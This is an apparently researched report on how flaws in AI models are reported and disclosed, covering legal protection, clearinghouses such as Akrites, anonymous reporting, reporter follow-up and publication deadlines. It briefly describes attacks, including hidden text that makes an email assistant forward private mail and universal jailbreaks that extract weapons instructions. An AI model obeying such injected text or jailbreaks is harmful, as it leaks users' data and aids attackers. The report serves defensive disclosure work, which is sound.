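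K&L Gates adds that the protection is not automatic even while the law is in force. A report sent through a university's platform might not count as sharing with the federal government. Protection looks even weaker for reports of AI flaws. A hijacked assistant that leaks private mail resembles the threats Congress had in mind, but a model that gives dangerous medical advice involves no attacker and probably falls outside a cybersecurity law. An AI clearinghouse would need its own legal basis for such reports, particularly if competing developers discussed their defenses with each other.

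Researchers have a different protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has instructed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main US computer crime law for good-faith security research. The department can change this policy at any time, and the policy does not affect state laws or stop a company from suing.

### Akrites

The Linux Foundation (2026), which supports many widely used open-source projects, announced Akrites on June 25, an effort to find, fix and disclose vulnerabilities in critical open-source software. Akrites has roughly 20 founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, as well as banks and security companies. Like Gold Eagle, it deals with flaws in software, and AI is mainly a way of finding them.

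Besides passing on reports, Akrites has a shared response team to help maintainers repair their code, and each member must pay a fee and contribute between one and ten engineers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. The team addresses a weakness of most reporting channels, which tell volunteer maintainers about a problem without helping them fix it.

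The project's main platform builds on VINCE and adds language models to detect duplicates and draft patches. Two months after the launch, Akrites had received thousands of reports, and its chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, estimated that 30% were duplicates. The team was preparing a security audit and planned to start taking automated reports in September. Robinson said the finished platform would be open source, so others could run it for their own purposes.

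### What could transfer to AI flaws

An AI clearinghouse would need the same private case files, contact lists and embargo dates, so it could adapt the Akrites platform instead of building its own. FLARE-AI could handle intake because it already generates machine-readable reports.

Duplicate detection would transfer less easily to AI flaws. Two reports about the same software bug often point to the same part of the code, but it is hard to tell from the wording of two jailbreaks whether they exploit the same weakness. Security researchers who tested FLARE-AI worried that small variations on a prompt could flood the system, and they suggested comparing reports by meaning. That would help analysts group similar reports, though usually only a developer with access to the model and its filters could confirm that a single fix covers them all.

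The shared response team is the hardest part to copy. Akrites engineers can repair open-source software because they can read and change the code, but they couldn't retrain ChatGPT or adjust its filters. They could help with models whose parameters are public, but people who had already downloaded an old version might keep using it. For closed models, shared training examples and test questions are probably the closest equivalent.

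A software coordinator can also often identify affected products from lists of their components. The equivalent for AI would be a record of which model and version each product uses. Until such a record exists, a coordinator can notify the main developers but will miss many of the companies that use their models. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future versions of FLARE-AI to handle flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's model.

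Akrites offers some encouragement about cooperation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to pay for a common response to flaws in software they all use. Getting them to reveal flaws in their own competing products would be harder, because each report may embarrass the company concerned. A narrow agreement on universal jailbreaks would be a sensible start, because every developer benefits from hearing about attacks on the others.

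### The risks of bringing reports together

A central store of unfixed flaws is an obvious target for hackers. Moussouris warns that they could hit the "bug jackpot" by breaking into VINCE instead of attacking more than a thousand projects and companies one by one. The danger would be at least as great for a store of working jailbreaks, since many can be used without technical skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearinghouse to host data for training filters, which would make it an even more attractive target.

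FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports, so it has no central store, but its users may send copies to a dozen recipients, any of which could be breached. A single well-guarded case file held by a coordinator could be safer than a dozen copies. The coordinator could also send each company a short notice of which model is affected and how serious the problem is, and release the working prompt only to a named specialist who asks for it. It could delete the prompt once all the affected companies have confirmed a fix.

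A report can also leak if it goes to the wrong place. Suppose a researcher finds an unfixed jailbreak and reports that harm has already occurred, because the model produced dangerous text during a test. FLARE-AI could then suggest sending the report to an incident database, which exists to make incidents public. Limiting what databases receive reduces the risk, but a researcher may put the whole method in the description without realizing who will read it. It would be safer to suggest only the developer and a coordinator while someone could still exploit the flaw, and add the databases after a fix.

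Easy distribution can also multiply the time wasted on careless reports, a greater concern since GitHub and curl experienced a surge in machine-written reports. A report that would waste one analyst's time at a single company could waste the time of ten if sent through a shared form. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse a system that lacks proper access controls. Having one coordinator check each report before anyone else receives it would prevent much of this waste, but the system could then handle only as many reports as that coordinator's staff could check.

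Smaller developers could benefit less from shared reporting. Longpre and colleagues expect large organizations to find it easier to connect their systems to machine-readable reports. FLARE-AI can also send reports by email, but many AI vendors lack a suitable address. Contributing to a coalition like Akrites is also harder for small developers, because a company with five engineers can't easily lend one. An AI clearinghouse could let small developers receive warnings for free and ask only the large ones for money and staff.

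Coordinators could also become too numerous. Besides Gold Eagle and Akrites, IBM and Red Hat have started Lightwell, and Chainguard has started Athena. Lorenc hopes they will work together and expects every vulnerability to come with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order." Researchers would then again have to work out where to send a report.

None of these systems can make an AI company take part. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. In software, a coordinator has some leverage over an unresponsive vendor because it can publish an advisory when the embargo ends. Customers can then protect themselves by turning off a feature or switching products. But a coordinator can't credibly threaten to publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons, because doing so would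 mainly help attackers.

A coordinator could instead announce that a particular model still has a confirmed universal jailbreak after 90 days, without describing the jailbreak. It could check this without the company's help by running the jailbreak again on the public version of the model. However, it would need permission, because most developers' usage rules forbid this kind of test.

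## Whether reporters should be able to stay anonymous

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would check the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak, while FLARE-AI lets people leave out their contact details. People who fear the consequences may not report a flaw if they have to give their name, but a company that can't contact the reporter can't ask questions, pay a reward or agree on a publication date.

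### Anonymous, pseudonymous and confidential reports

A report is *anonymous* when nobody knows who sent it. It is *pseudonymous* when the recipient knows the sender only by a stable alias, such as a HackerOne username, and *confidential* when the recipient knows who the sender is but keeps it secret.

A server can record a reporter's network address even if the web form doesn't ask for a name. GlobaLeaks is a free program for running whistleblowing websites. Its *Threat model* treats users as anonymous only if they connect through Tor (a network that conceals their address), take care to protect their identity, and don't tell the recipients who they are. Users who withhold their names but connect with an ordinary browser are at best confidential, because a third party might have logged their address.

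Because reporters can identify themselves later but can't become anonymous again once they have, a channel should ask for a reporter's identity only when it needs it, for example when it offers a reward, rather than on the first page of the form.

Only three systems in the survey by Longpre and colleagues allowed anonymity: Anthropic's HackerOne disclosure form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. Anthropic's form has since closed, and the bounty that replaced it requires a HackerOne username, so reporters can be pseudonymous but not anonymous. The AI Incident Database is the wrong place for an unfixed flaw. The remaining option, CERT/CC, takes only vulnerabilities and sends no updates to people without an account. Researchers complained to Longpre and colleagues that channels often didn't make clear whether they allowed anonymity.

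### Who needs which level

| Reporter | Main fear | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Employee or contractor of an AI company | Dismissal, or a lawsuit for breaking confidentiality | Anonymous, with a way to answer questions |
| User who broke the usage rules while testing | Losing the account | Anonymous, or confidential with an independent coordinator |
| Researcher who wants credit but fears a lawsuit | Legal action before publication | Confidential with a coordinator, then named |
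| Frequent tester who avoids publicity | Harassment or unwanted attention | Pseudonymous |
| Ordinary user reporting a private conversation | Exposure of personal details | Confidential |

Employees have the most to lose and are the easiest to identify. GlobaLeaks warns that it can't protect people whose reports contain information that only they had or that they had recently viewed. If only five people saw an internal test result, the company can narrow its search to those five, regardless of what software the reporter used.

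When users test a model without permission, their evidence of a flaw is often also evidence that they broke the rules. Piao and colleagues quote one vendor's ban on "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which is broad enough to worry a cautious tester. Losing an account would also stop a researcher from checking whether the company had fixed the problem.

Independent researchers usually want public credit, so permanent anonymity does not suit them well. They mainly need to keep their names from the company until it has fixed the flaw. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could know who they are in the meantime.

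A stable alias works well for people who report often, because staff can recognize someone whose earlier reports were right. But it also links that person's reports, so an identifying detail accidentally left in one can reveal who wrote them all.

### What can reveal a reporter

News organizations use a system called SecureDrop to receive documents from anonymous sources. SecureDrop's *Before You Submit* tells sources not to connect from their home internet or their employer's network or equipment. It recommends a busy café that they don't normally visit. Tor hides which site a person is using, but anyone monitoring the network can still see that the person is using Tor. If only one employee used Tor at the office on the day a report arrived, the company might be able to work out who sent it.

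The computer also keeps traces, such as bookmarks, synchronized files and a record that someone installed Tor Browser. For the most sensitive disclosures, SecureDrop suggests buying a separate computer with cash. Few people reporting a biased image generator would go to that trouble, and most don't need to. These precautions are for employees and others with powerful opponents.

Files are a more common risk, because documents and photographs often contain metadata such as the author's name. GlobaLeaks doesn't remove this metadata automatically, because it may be part of the evidence. The metadata-removal tool mat2 strips only the standard kinds, according to its *Threat Model*, and leaves the content, watermarks and writing style unchanged. Its developers recommend plain text to people who really want to be anonymous. Plain text is enough to report many AI flaws, since both the prompt and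 the answer are text. Screenshots are riskier, because they can show an account name or the titles of earlier chats.

Investigators can identify an author by habits of wording and punctuation, a technique called stylometry. People who find jailbreaks often discuss them online, and investigators can compare those posts with a report. A form with multiple-choice questions reveals less of a reporter's style than a long email does. A reporter could also have a language model rewrite the text, but using the affected company's own chatbot would give the company a draft of the report.

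Paying reporters makes it harder for them to stay anonymous, because bounty platforms collect tax details. Even without a reward, a reporter who tests through a paid subscription uses an account linked to a bank card.

The AI company's own logs may be the greatest threat to a reporter's anonymity, because most people test hosted models through an account. A long prompt copied into a report could match only one conversation in the logs. Quoting the answer could be just as revealing, since models' output is usually partly random and the same long answer rarely appears twice. Tor would not help a reporter who had signed in under a real name. This is an inference from how hosted models work, not a documented case of a company tracing a reporter.

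However, developers want to connect reports with conversations. FLARE-AI has an optional field for session identifiers, which let the recipient retrieve the relevant logs, and several developers asked Longpre and colleagues for something more convenient, such as automatically generated links. Such links would help engineers reproduce the flaw, but they would also lead to the account of a reporter who wanted to stay anonymous.

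A coordinator could reduce the risk by reproducing the flaw from its own account and sending the company that transcript instead. But once the company understands the method, it has good reason to search its logs for others who used it, since some may be attackers, and that search would also find the reporter. Software can't solve this problem, so the reporter also needs a promise from the company about what it will do with the results. The risk disappears only for models that people can download and run on their own computers, where the developer has no logs.

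### How a two-way anonymous inbox works

An anonymous reporter doesn't have to be out of reach. SecureDrop's *How To Submit* and SecureDrop's *After You Submit* explain how a source can hold a conversation with a journalist without giving an email address:

1. The source opens the news organization's SecureDrop page in Tor Browser. The page's address ends in ".onion" and works only through Tor.
2. SecureDrop generates a secret codename. The source should memorize it and destroy any written copy.
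3. The source writes a message or uploads a file of up to 500 megabytes, then logs out.
4. The journalist sees the message under a two-word pseudonym and writes a reply, which SecureDrop stores.
5. The source returns later, enters the codename, reads the reply and deletes it, so that anyone who learns the codename can't read the old exchange.

SecureDrop's *Using the Journalist Workstation* adds that a checkmark then appears next to the reply, so the journalist knows the source has read it.

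GlobaLeaks works similarly, but gives the reporter a random 16-digit code after the first submission. GlobaLeaks' *Application security* explains that the code looks like a phone number, which makes it easier to hide. There are 10 quadrillion possible codes, so on a site with 1,000 open reports, a random guess has a one in 10 trillion chance of opening a report. Someone who tried 1,000 codes an hour would need more than a million years on average to find a working one.

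With an inbox like this, an analyst at an AI company could ask which version of the model the reporter used, or whether the jailbreak still worked after a fix. The reporter could add new evidence to the same case. This technically makes the reporter pseudonymous within that case, but getting a new code for every report leaves no obvious link between the reports.

The main weakness is that the system doesn't notify reporters of new questions. If a reporter logs in once a week, three rounds of questions take about three weeks. A reporter who loses the code can't get back into the conversation, because the system has no email address to send a new code to. GlobaLeaks also deletes reports after 90 days by default, to limit what a thief could steal. An AI company would need to keep reports longer, or one could be deleted at the end of a 90-day embargo, just as the two sides were due to discuss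 publication.

The software is free, and a site can send reports on different topics, such as biological weapons, to different recipients. It would be better for a coordinator than an AI company to run the inbox, because the coordinator has no logs of the reporter's conversations with the model.

### FLARE-AI's optional contact details

An early version of FLARE-AI required contact details. Longpre and colleagues made them optional after people objected that the requirement was a barrier to anonymous reporting. The form still strongly encourages reporters to provide them and explains how these details help with follow-up and coordinated disclosure.

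The paper doesn't describe an inbox that an anonymous reporter could return to. If a report omits both contact details and the optional steps to reproduce the flaw, staff can't ask for the steps, and the report may be useless.

The paper is also unclear about what the system records. According to its main text, people can create and download a report without identifying themselves, yet a "reporter identifier" is one of the six required fields. Both can be true if the identifier is only a label. The technical appendix mentions one-way hashed identifiers, meaning that software converts the original identifier into a string that nobody can directly convert back. But the sample report includes the author's email address in plain text, so it is unclear when this conversion happens.

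Hashing would protect an email address only weakly. Anyone with a list of AI researchers' addresses could hash each one in the same way and look for a match, unless the system also mixed in a secret value. A random code for each report would be safer. It could double as a login for a GlobaLeaks-style inbox, which would give anonymous reporters the follow-up that FLARE-AI now lacks.

### The EU's two channels

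The EU has an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations of its AI Act, but only insiders can use it. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces parts of the act, opened it at the end of November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to certain AI providers can submit reports in any official EU language, upload documents and answer follow-up questions while remaining anonymous. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those eligible.

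Everyone else has to use a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which is "not an anonymous reporting channel". Complainants must give their identity and contact details so that the office can assess and handle the complaint. The office promises to keep complaints confidential and asks for consent before referring one to another authority.

This division makes some sense, because an employee who exposes an employer usually takes a greater risk than a dissatisfied customer. It works less well for an outside researcher reporting a universal jailbreak. The researcher has no professional connection to the provider, and the complaints form excludes violations of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of providers of general-purpose models. Businesses that build on these models have their own complaints channel for those articles. An independent researcher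 may therefore have no suitable EU channel, named or anonymous.

Even for insiders, the tool is mainly a way to report lawbreaking. An engineer could use it to reveal that a company had concealed a dangerous flaw, but a bug the company was properly fixing would probably not qualify.

Anonymity was especially important in the tool's first months. Pingen explained in January 2026 that the EU's legal protection against retaliation wouldn't automatically cover reports of AI Act violations until August 2, 2026. Until then, whistleblowers had to rely mainly on confidentiality, although the law already protected some reports about matters such as product safety and privacy.

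### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Pilots have a similar problem when reporting a danger that involves their own mistake, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, can punish them for breaking its rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no enforcement role, to collect the reports. FAA's *NASA Reporting* describes NASA as an "honest broker" between the two sides. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in April 1976 and still takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

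The system takes confidential reports and makes them anonymous later. Reporters write their name and telephone numbers on a strip at the top of the form. According to NASA (2021), two experts read every report within three to five days, and each has at least ten years of experience in a field such as flying or maintenance. An analyst may then call the reporter for clarification, according to an older edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Afterwards, NASA removes all identifying details and returns the strip with a time stamp as proof of filing.

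NASA returns the strip bearing the reporter's name and keeps no copy unless the report describes an accident or a crime, according to the instructions reproduced in Johnson's *Incident Reporting Schemes*. People are told on the form not to use it for either. For other reports, a leak or a demand from the FAA could reveal a name only during the short period before NASA returns the strip. The FAA has also agreed not to use the reports for disciplinary action.

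NASA handled 106,087 reports in 2023. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from an aviation safety group, gives an average of about 11,000 a month for the first half of 2025. Aviation workers trust the system enough to use it, but these totals don't show how much of that trust comes from the removal of names and how much from the FAA's promise.

An AI coordinator could copy NASA's interview and receipt, but it would have to remove identifying details differently. NASA can delete the names of companies as well as people, because other airlines can learn from a near miss without knowing whose aircraft was involved. A report about an AI flaw is of little use unless the recipient knows which model has it. The report also usually needs to include a prompt, which the company may be able to find in its logs and use to identify the reporter.

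NASA can also discard the reporter's phone number after one conversation, whereas fixing an AI flaw may take months of questions and retests. A coordinator could interview the reporter, confirm the flaw and then replace the name with an inbox code. The reporter would remain reachable, and a later break-in would expose no names. But the coordinator would need enough experts to do this promptly, and NASA's standard of two readers for every report would be hard to match.

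### The case for knowing who reports

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity makes it harder to contact reporters, verify their claims and coordinate publication. An anonymous inbox solves much of the contact problem. How much anonymity hinders verification depends on the flaw. If somebody reports a universal jailbreak, staff can test it without knowing who sent it. But if the report is that a chatbot spent several weeks encouraging someone to stop taking medication, staff would need to see the conversation and perhaps speak to the person.

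Controlling when a flaw is published is a harder problem, because a company can't enforce an embargo against someone it can't identify. But the threat of a lawsuit is a poor basis for an embargo anyway, and anonymous reporters who warn the company have already shown some willingness to cooperate.

GlobaLeaks advises organizations that recipients may follow up on an anonymous tip but must follow up on a formal report from a named person. That rule would be dangerous for AI flaws, because a working jailbreak for chemical weapons needs attention whether or not anyone signed the report. The duty to investigate should depend on how serious the claim is and how easily staff can test it.

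Anonymity also makes abuse easier. GlobaLeaks slows automated submissions by making each visitor's browser solve a small computing problem, and it normally accepts no more than ten reports an hour on each site. That still allows 240 a day, enough to overwhelm a small team. A hostile user could also fill the quota and block a genuine reporter. Anonymous attachments may contain malware, so GlobaLeaks recommends opening them on a computer with no network connection.

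Requiring an account doesn't prevent abuse either, as the curl project found on HackerOne. A full identity check would deter abuse more strongly, but it would also discourage reporters who have something to fear.

There is little direct evidence on whether anonymous reports are less reliable, so claims that they are better or worse are mostly guesses. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor Piao and colleagues compared how often anonymous and named reports proved valid. A program that accepted both could publish those figures, but it would need to compare reports of similar kinds of flaw. Employees with inside knowledge may be more likely than other people to report anonymously, and so may pranksters.

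Payment is the clearest case where somebody needs to know the reporter's name. Piao and colleagues found that 38% of vendor policies that mention AI restrict who may participate, compared with 28% of those that don't. These clauses often bar people who are from certain countries or subject to export controls from participating or receiving rewards. A company can't check whether an anonymous reporter is eligible, but it can still read the report. It could confirm the flaw, offer a reward through the inbox and let the reporter decide whether to give up anonymity for the money. A bounty platform could also verify the reporter's identity and pay the reward without telling the AI company who received it.

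Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the identity checks at their clearinghouse "know-your-customer accreditation", a term from banking. They don't explain why the checks should apply to everybody, but there is a good argument for them in the most dangerous cases. Suppose someone gets a model to produce instructions for a nerve agent and doesn't know whether they would work. If the clearinghouse has a chemist assess the report and then tells the sender that it is valid and extremely severe, it may have told a would-be attacker that the instructions work. An anonymous two-way inbox would make it easy for attackers to check instructions this way.

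The clearinghouse could avoid the problem without turning anonymous reporters away. It could accept any report but tell unidentified senders only that staff had received it and, later, that the case was closed. Only people who had passed an identity check would receive the severity rating and technical feedback. An anonymous sender of a genuine warning would learn less, but the developer could still fix the flaw.

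Mandatory checks would also conflict with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own concern for researchers whose testing breaks usage policies. A clearinghouse that verified everyone would hold a list of people who had broken those policies, along with the evidence. It would have to protect that list from hackers and from companies that might demand it in court. NASA's practice of returning the identification strip is a better model because it leaves the organization with no name to hand over.

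### Whether safe harbor would remove the need

Many outside researchers would have less reason to hide if every AI company promised not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbor clause in 67% of the vendor policies that mention AI (roughly 32 of 48) and 18% of the rest (roughly 22 of 120). Including the 96 vendors with no reporting channel, only about a fifth of the 264 vendors have such a clause.

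Vendors that mention AI tend to have more complete policies in general, so the higher figure doesn't mean that companies have decided to protect AI testers in particular. Piao and colleagues also recorded only whether a policy had a safe harbor clause, so the figures don't show how many of these clauses cover adversarial testing of models, which Anthropic's does not.

An effective clause would name such testing as a protected activity and rule out both account bans and lawsuits. A company can't reasonably promise never to search its logs for a dangerous method, but the clause should also promise not to penalize an account that turns out to belong to the person who reported the method. The reporter would need proof of having filed the report, which a time-stamped receipt could provide, much as the strip NASA returns to pilots proves that they filed one.

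Safe harbor binds only the company that offers it, so a prosecutor, or another company whose service the researcher used during the test, could still take legal action. Longpre and colleagues describe US copyright law's exemptions for security research as limited. Safe harbor for outside researchers also doesn't protect the company's own employees, who may have signed confidentiality agreements. They would still need anonymity and laws against retaliation.

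The company also usually decides whether someone acted in good faith, so reporters have reason to be careful even when a clause seems to cover them. With an anonymous inbox, they could describe how they found the flaw, ask whether the company considers the testing protected, and give their names only after getting a clear answer.

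## What reporters are told after they submit

An anonymous inbox lets a company and a reporter write to each other, but this only helps if the company replies. Slow or missing replies are among the most common complaints from people who report software bugs, and AI flaws usually need more discussion than software bugs do.

### Why one message is seldom enough

Suppose a researcher reports that hidden text can make an email assistant forward private mail. An analyst tries the attack ten times, and the assistant ignores the text every time. The researcher may have used another version of the model or a setting that lets the assistant act without asking, or the attack may work only occasionally. The analyst has to ask the researcher when the attack worked, how often and with which settings.

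A longer form wouldn't remove the need to ask reporters questions. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some recipients will need more information than any single form can reasonably collect. If staff don't ask for it, they may close a genuine report because they couldn't reproduce the problem. Five vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues already give poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding some AI problems from their programs.

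Researchers also need information to decide when to publish. After two months of silence, they can't tell whether engineers are a week away from a fix or nobody has read the report. Publishing would expose users unnecessarily in the first case, while waiting in the second would only give attackers more time to find the same flaw. The University of Twente in the Netherlands expects anyone who receives a vulnerability report from its researchers to acknowledge it as soon as possible and confirm whether it contains enough information.

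### A working exchange

The table lists what a company should tell a reporter, with the email assistant as the example.

| Step | What the company sends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Confirmation that a person has the report, and a date for the next message | An analyst will test the attack by Friday |
| Case number | One identifier for all later messages | The researcher adds a second transcript to the same case |
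| Named status | The current stage and who has to act next | "Reproducing: waiting for our staff" |
| Questions | A specific request, with an account of what staff have tried | Ten attempts failed on the website; did the researcher use the phone app? |
| Decision with reasons | The outcome, and the rule or test result behind it | Accepted as severe, because a stranger can obtain private mail |
| Appeal | A route to someone who did not make the decision | The researcher disputes a lower rating and sends new evidence |
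| Notice of fix | What changed and when, with permission to test again | The assistant now asks before it forwards anything |
| Agreed publication | A date, and a list of details to withhold | Both sides publish two weeks after the fix, without the exact text |

CERT/CC divides a vendor's work into stages, from receiving a report to distributing the patch and publishing, and these could serve as status names with a few changes. For example, a company that runs its own model has no patch to distribute, but it may need to tell the reporter that a correction is waiting for the next round of training. The status should also show who has to act next. Otherwise a case marked "more information needed" can sit for months while each side waits for the other.

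When staff reject a report, the details they give the reporter should depend on the reason. If the report is out of scope, staff can cite the rule. If they couldn't reproduce the flaw, they should give the model version and the number of attempts. If the report is a duplicate, they can give the date of the earlier report and describe the shared cause. Reporters who are told only "not applicable" don't have the details they would need to correct a mistake.

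For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent expert hear appeals and apply a published grading standard. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and its public statistics would include those cases, so outsiders could see if it regularly graded flaws too low. Expert review is expensive, so it makes the most sense for disputes over serious flaws.

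Telling the reporter about a fix also lets them check that it works. They may find, for example, that a new filter blocks the original wording of an attack but misses a simple variation. CERT/CC says that if the reporter has stopped replying by then, the vendor can stop trying to reach them but should still finish the fix and publication without them.

Staff should record the publication agreement separately from progress on the fix, because a flaw may be fixed while the embargo continues, or become public before anyone has fixed it. Vultron, a protocol CERT/CC has proposed for disclosure cases, makes this separation. CERT/CC's *ISO/IEC 29147:2018 Crosswalk*, which compares Vultron with that international standard, lists one model for managing the report and another for managing the embargo.

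### What bug hunters complain about

The best evidence of what goes wrong comes from ordinary software. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked people who look for bugs in return for rewards what helps and hinders them. They presented their paper, *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

In a 2019 survey, 56 bug hunters listed what affected their work. Researchers condensed the answers into 54 factors, including 16 challenges, and asked 159 hunters to rate each one on a seven-point scale. They probably recruited most of the 159 by directly messaging people with public reports on HackerOne or Bugcrowd. They also interviewed 24 hunters from the two surveys, for an average of 43 minutes each.

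The team analyzed the ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, which uses only whether a hunter rated one challenge above another. Averaging the ratings would have required assuming that the steps on the scale were equal, for example that "very" is as far from "extremely" as it is from "moderately". The model gives each challenge a *worth*, and the 16 worths add up to 1. If two challenges have worths *a* and *b*, the estimated probability that a hunter considers the first more important is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

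| Challenge | Hunters who listed it, out of 56 | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or missing responses | 30 | 0.130 |
| Dissatisfaction with responses, such as a lowered severity | 26 | 0.120 |
| Unclear scope | 3 | 0.082 |
| Poor support from the platform, such as in mediation | 1 | 0.079 |
| Too many reports marked as duplicates | 4 | 0.078 |
| Managers who are difficult to work with | 23 | 0.044 |
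| Limits on publication | 2 | 0.041 |
| Fear of legal threats | 2 | 0.028 |

Slow or missing responses ranked first. Under the model, a hunter has about a 63% chance of ranking them above duplicates (0.130/(0.130 + 0.078)), but only a 52% chance of ranking them above dissatisfaction with responses. Unsatisfactory responses therefore bother hunters almost as much as slow or missing ones.

Hunters also meant different things by "response time." In the interviews, five meant the time until payment, while others meant the time until the first reply, the severity rating or the patch. A company that promises only a quick acknowledgment could therefore keep its promise and still frustrate most of its reporters.

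Sixteen of the 24 interviewees remembered disagreeing with a decision, usually about whether a bug was valid, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate, or whether they could publish it. Eight said staff had misunderstood reports. One described programs that ask for more information, fix the bug in the meantime, lower its severity and stop answering. Five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying them. The study can't establish whether they were right, but companies encourage such suspicions by not explaining their decisions. Four said that when their report was a duplicate, being added to the original report reassured them, even without a reward.

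Bad communication can also discourage reporting. Two interviewees said they might not report a potential bug if they expected an argument about scope. Hunters are partly to blame for poor communication, and six interviewees said that reports are sometimes unclear.

Bounty platforms offer to mediate disputes, but they generally can't overrule the company. Eight interviewees had negative views of mediation and five had positive ones. Those in favor said a mediator could explain a technical point to a manager who had missed it. Four others thought the platforms favored the companies because the companies pay them. An appeal system for AI flaws would face the same suspicion if the developer chose and paid the expert.

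Akgul and colleagues recommend more staff or, as a cheaper option, frequent updates on each report. The interviews give some support to frequent updates, since four hunters said they could accept late payment if the program kept them informed.

The interview numbers don't show how common each experience is, because each conversation covered only some of the topics. The surveys may also understate the problem, since they reached active hunters and probably missed people who had quit after bad treatment. These studies all concern software, and there seems to be no comparable study of people who report AI flaws. But communication should matter at least as much for AI, because analysts more often need the reporter's help to reproduce an AI flaw.

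### Promised and actual response times

Piao and colleagues checked whether vendors' policies included a service commitment, typically a time frame for responding to a report or resolving it. Such commitments appeared in 31% of the policies that don't mention AI and 65% of those that do. Only about a quarter of all 264 vendors made one, counting those with no reporting channel. Some set a fixed limit, such as 90 days, while others promised a reply "as soon as possible", which gives reporters no deadline to point to if the vendor is slow.

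These figures describe what companies promised. Piao and colleagues didn't submit reports and time the replies, and few cases are documented. They mention that Boucher and colleagues had earlier warned several companies that an invisible change to a text could disrupt their language models. Boucher's team got little response, and most of the companies did not make fixes at the time. Barton-Cooper sent a report to safety@x.ai and said about nine months later that he had received only an automated reply.

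Gleave says that developers listen to his well-connected nonprofit, FAR.AI, but dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. All three accounts come from reporters, and people who received a prompt, helpful reply have less reason to write about it.

Bounty platforms publish response times for some programs, but there seem to be no comparable public figures for reports about AI models' behavior. Developers could publish the median time to a first human reply, a decision and a fix. They should also publish the share of reports that never got an answer. Without that share, a company that answers half its reports in two days and ignores the rest could advertise a two-day response time.

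### What standards and laws require

ISO/IEC 29147, the main international standard for handling vulnerability reports, applies to vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure" (ISO, 2018), so it doesn't bind a company unless a contract or regulation makes it compulsory. ISO confirmed the current edition in 2024 and has marked it for revision.

The standard includes sections on tracking and acknowledging reports, assessing them, and staying in touch with the reporter. Under its European edition, ISO (2020), a published disclosure policy must name a preferred way to make contact. Saying what communication to expect is only recommended, and a disclosure timeline is optional. ISO explains that no fixed process could suit every case. The standard defines a vulnerability as a violation of a security policy, which leaves out problems such as a biased image generator.

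The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires a company to acknowledge an internal report within seven days. An impartial person or department must then stay in contact with the reporter, ask for more information if necessary, and provide feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. Feedback means telling the reporter what the company has done or plans to do, and why.

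Public authorities that receive such reports generally have the same deadlines of seven days and three months, although the three months can become six in justified cases. They must also tell the reporter the final outcome. Member states may let authorities close minor or repetitive reports without further action, but the authority must still give the reporter its reasons. During a surge of reports, authorities may handle the serious ones first, but the deadlines stay the same.

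The directive required EU member states to write these rules into national law. Those laws require private companies with at least 50 workers, and smaller ones in some sectors such as finance, to have an internal channel. The protection covers people who learn of certain breaches of EU law through their work, so someone who finds a jailbreak outside work has no right to a reply under these rules. A contractor hired to test a model might be protected, but the company has to open its internal channel only to its own workers.

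AI companies could still adopt the same limits for outsiders. Seven days is reasonable for acknowledging most reports, and Anthropic already promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary vulnerabilities within three business days. But three months is far too long to wait for an answer about a working jailbreak for biological weapons. Someone at the company should reply to such a report within a day.

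Under the directive, a person who has reported to an authority, either directly or after trying the company, can also publish with legal protection if nobody takes appropriate action in time. If the breach may pose an imminent danger to the public, the person doesn't have to wait. The directive doesn't give independent AI researchers this protection, so they have to negotiate publication with the company or set their own deadline.

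### Who controls publication

Companies want control over publication because they know when a fix will be ready and early publication can help attackers. Anthropic's bounty rules, for example, set no deadline for permitting publication, and the confidentiality agreements in private programs are more restrictive. Reporters object that a company with this control can delay indefinitely, and that a deadline would give it a reason to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also warn that mistreated researchers may publish anyway. They cite someone who recently released details of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a reminder of what can follow legal threats or broken promises.

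Some organizations that report or coordinate vulnerabilities therefore set their own deadlines. The security firm VulnCheck is among the strictest, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out deadline extensions and participation in programs that prohibit publication. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is more flexible in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026). These policies govern when the organization publishes what it knows, but they don't oblige the company that receives the report to answer.

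| Organization | Usual limit before publication | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor | Negotiable; sooner if there is strong evidence of attacks |
| Transluce | 60 days after notice, for security vulnerabilities in public systems | Longer by agreement, if the developer is making a good-faith effort |
| University of Twente | 90 days after the report | Negotiable |
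| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days if attackers are already using the vulnerability |

If a vulnerability becomes public before these deadlines, CERT/CC considers the embargo effectively over, even if the vendor hasn't finished a fix.

### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

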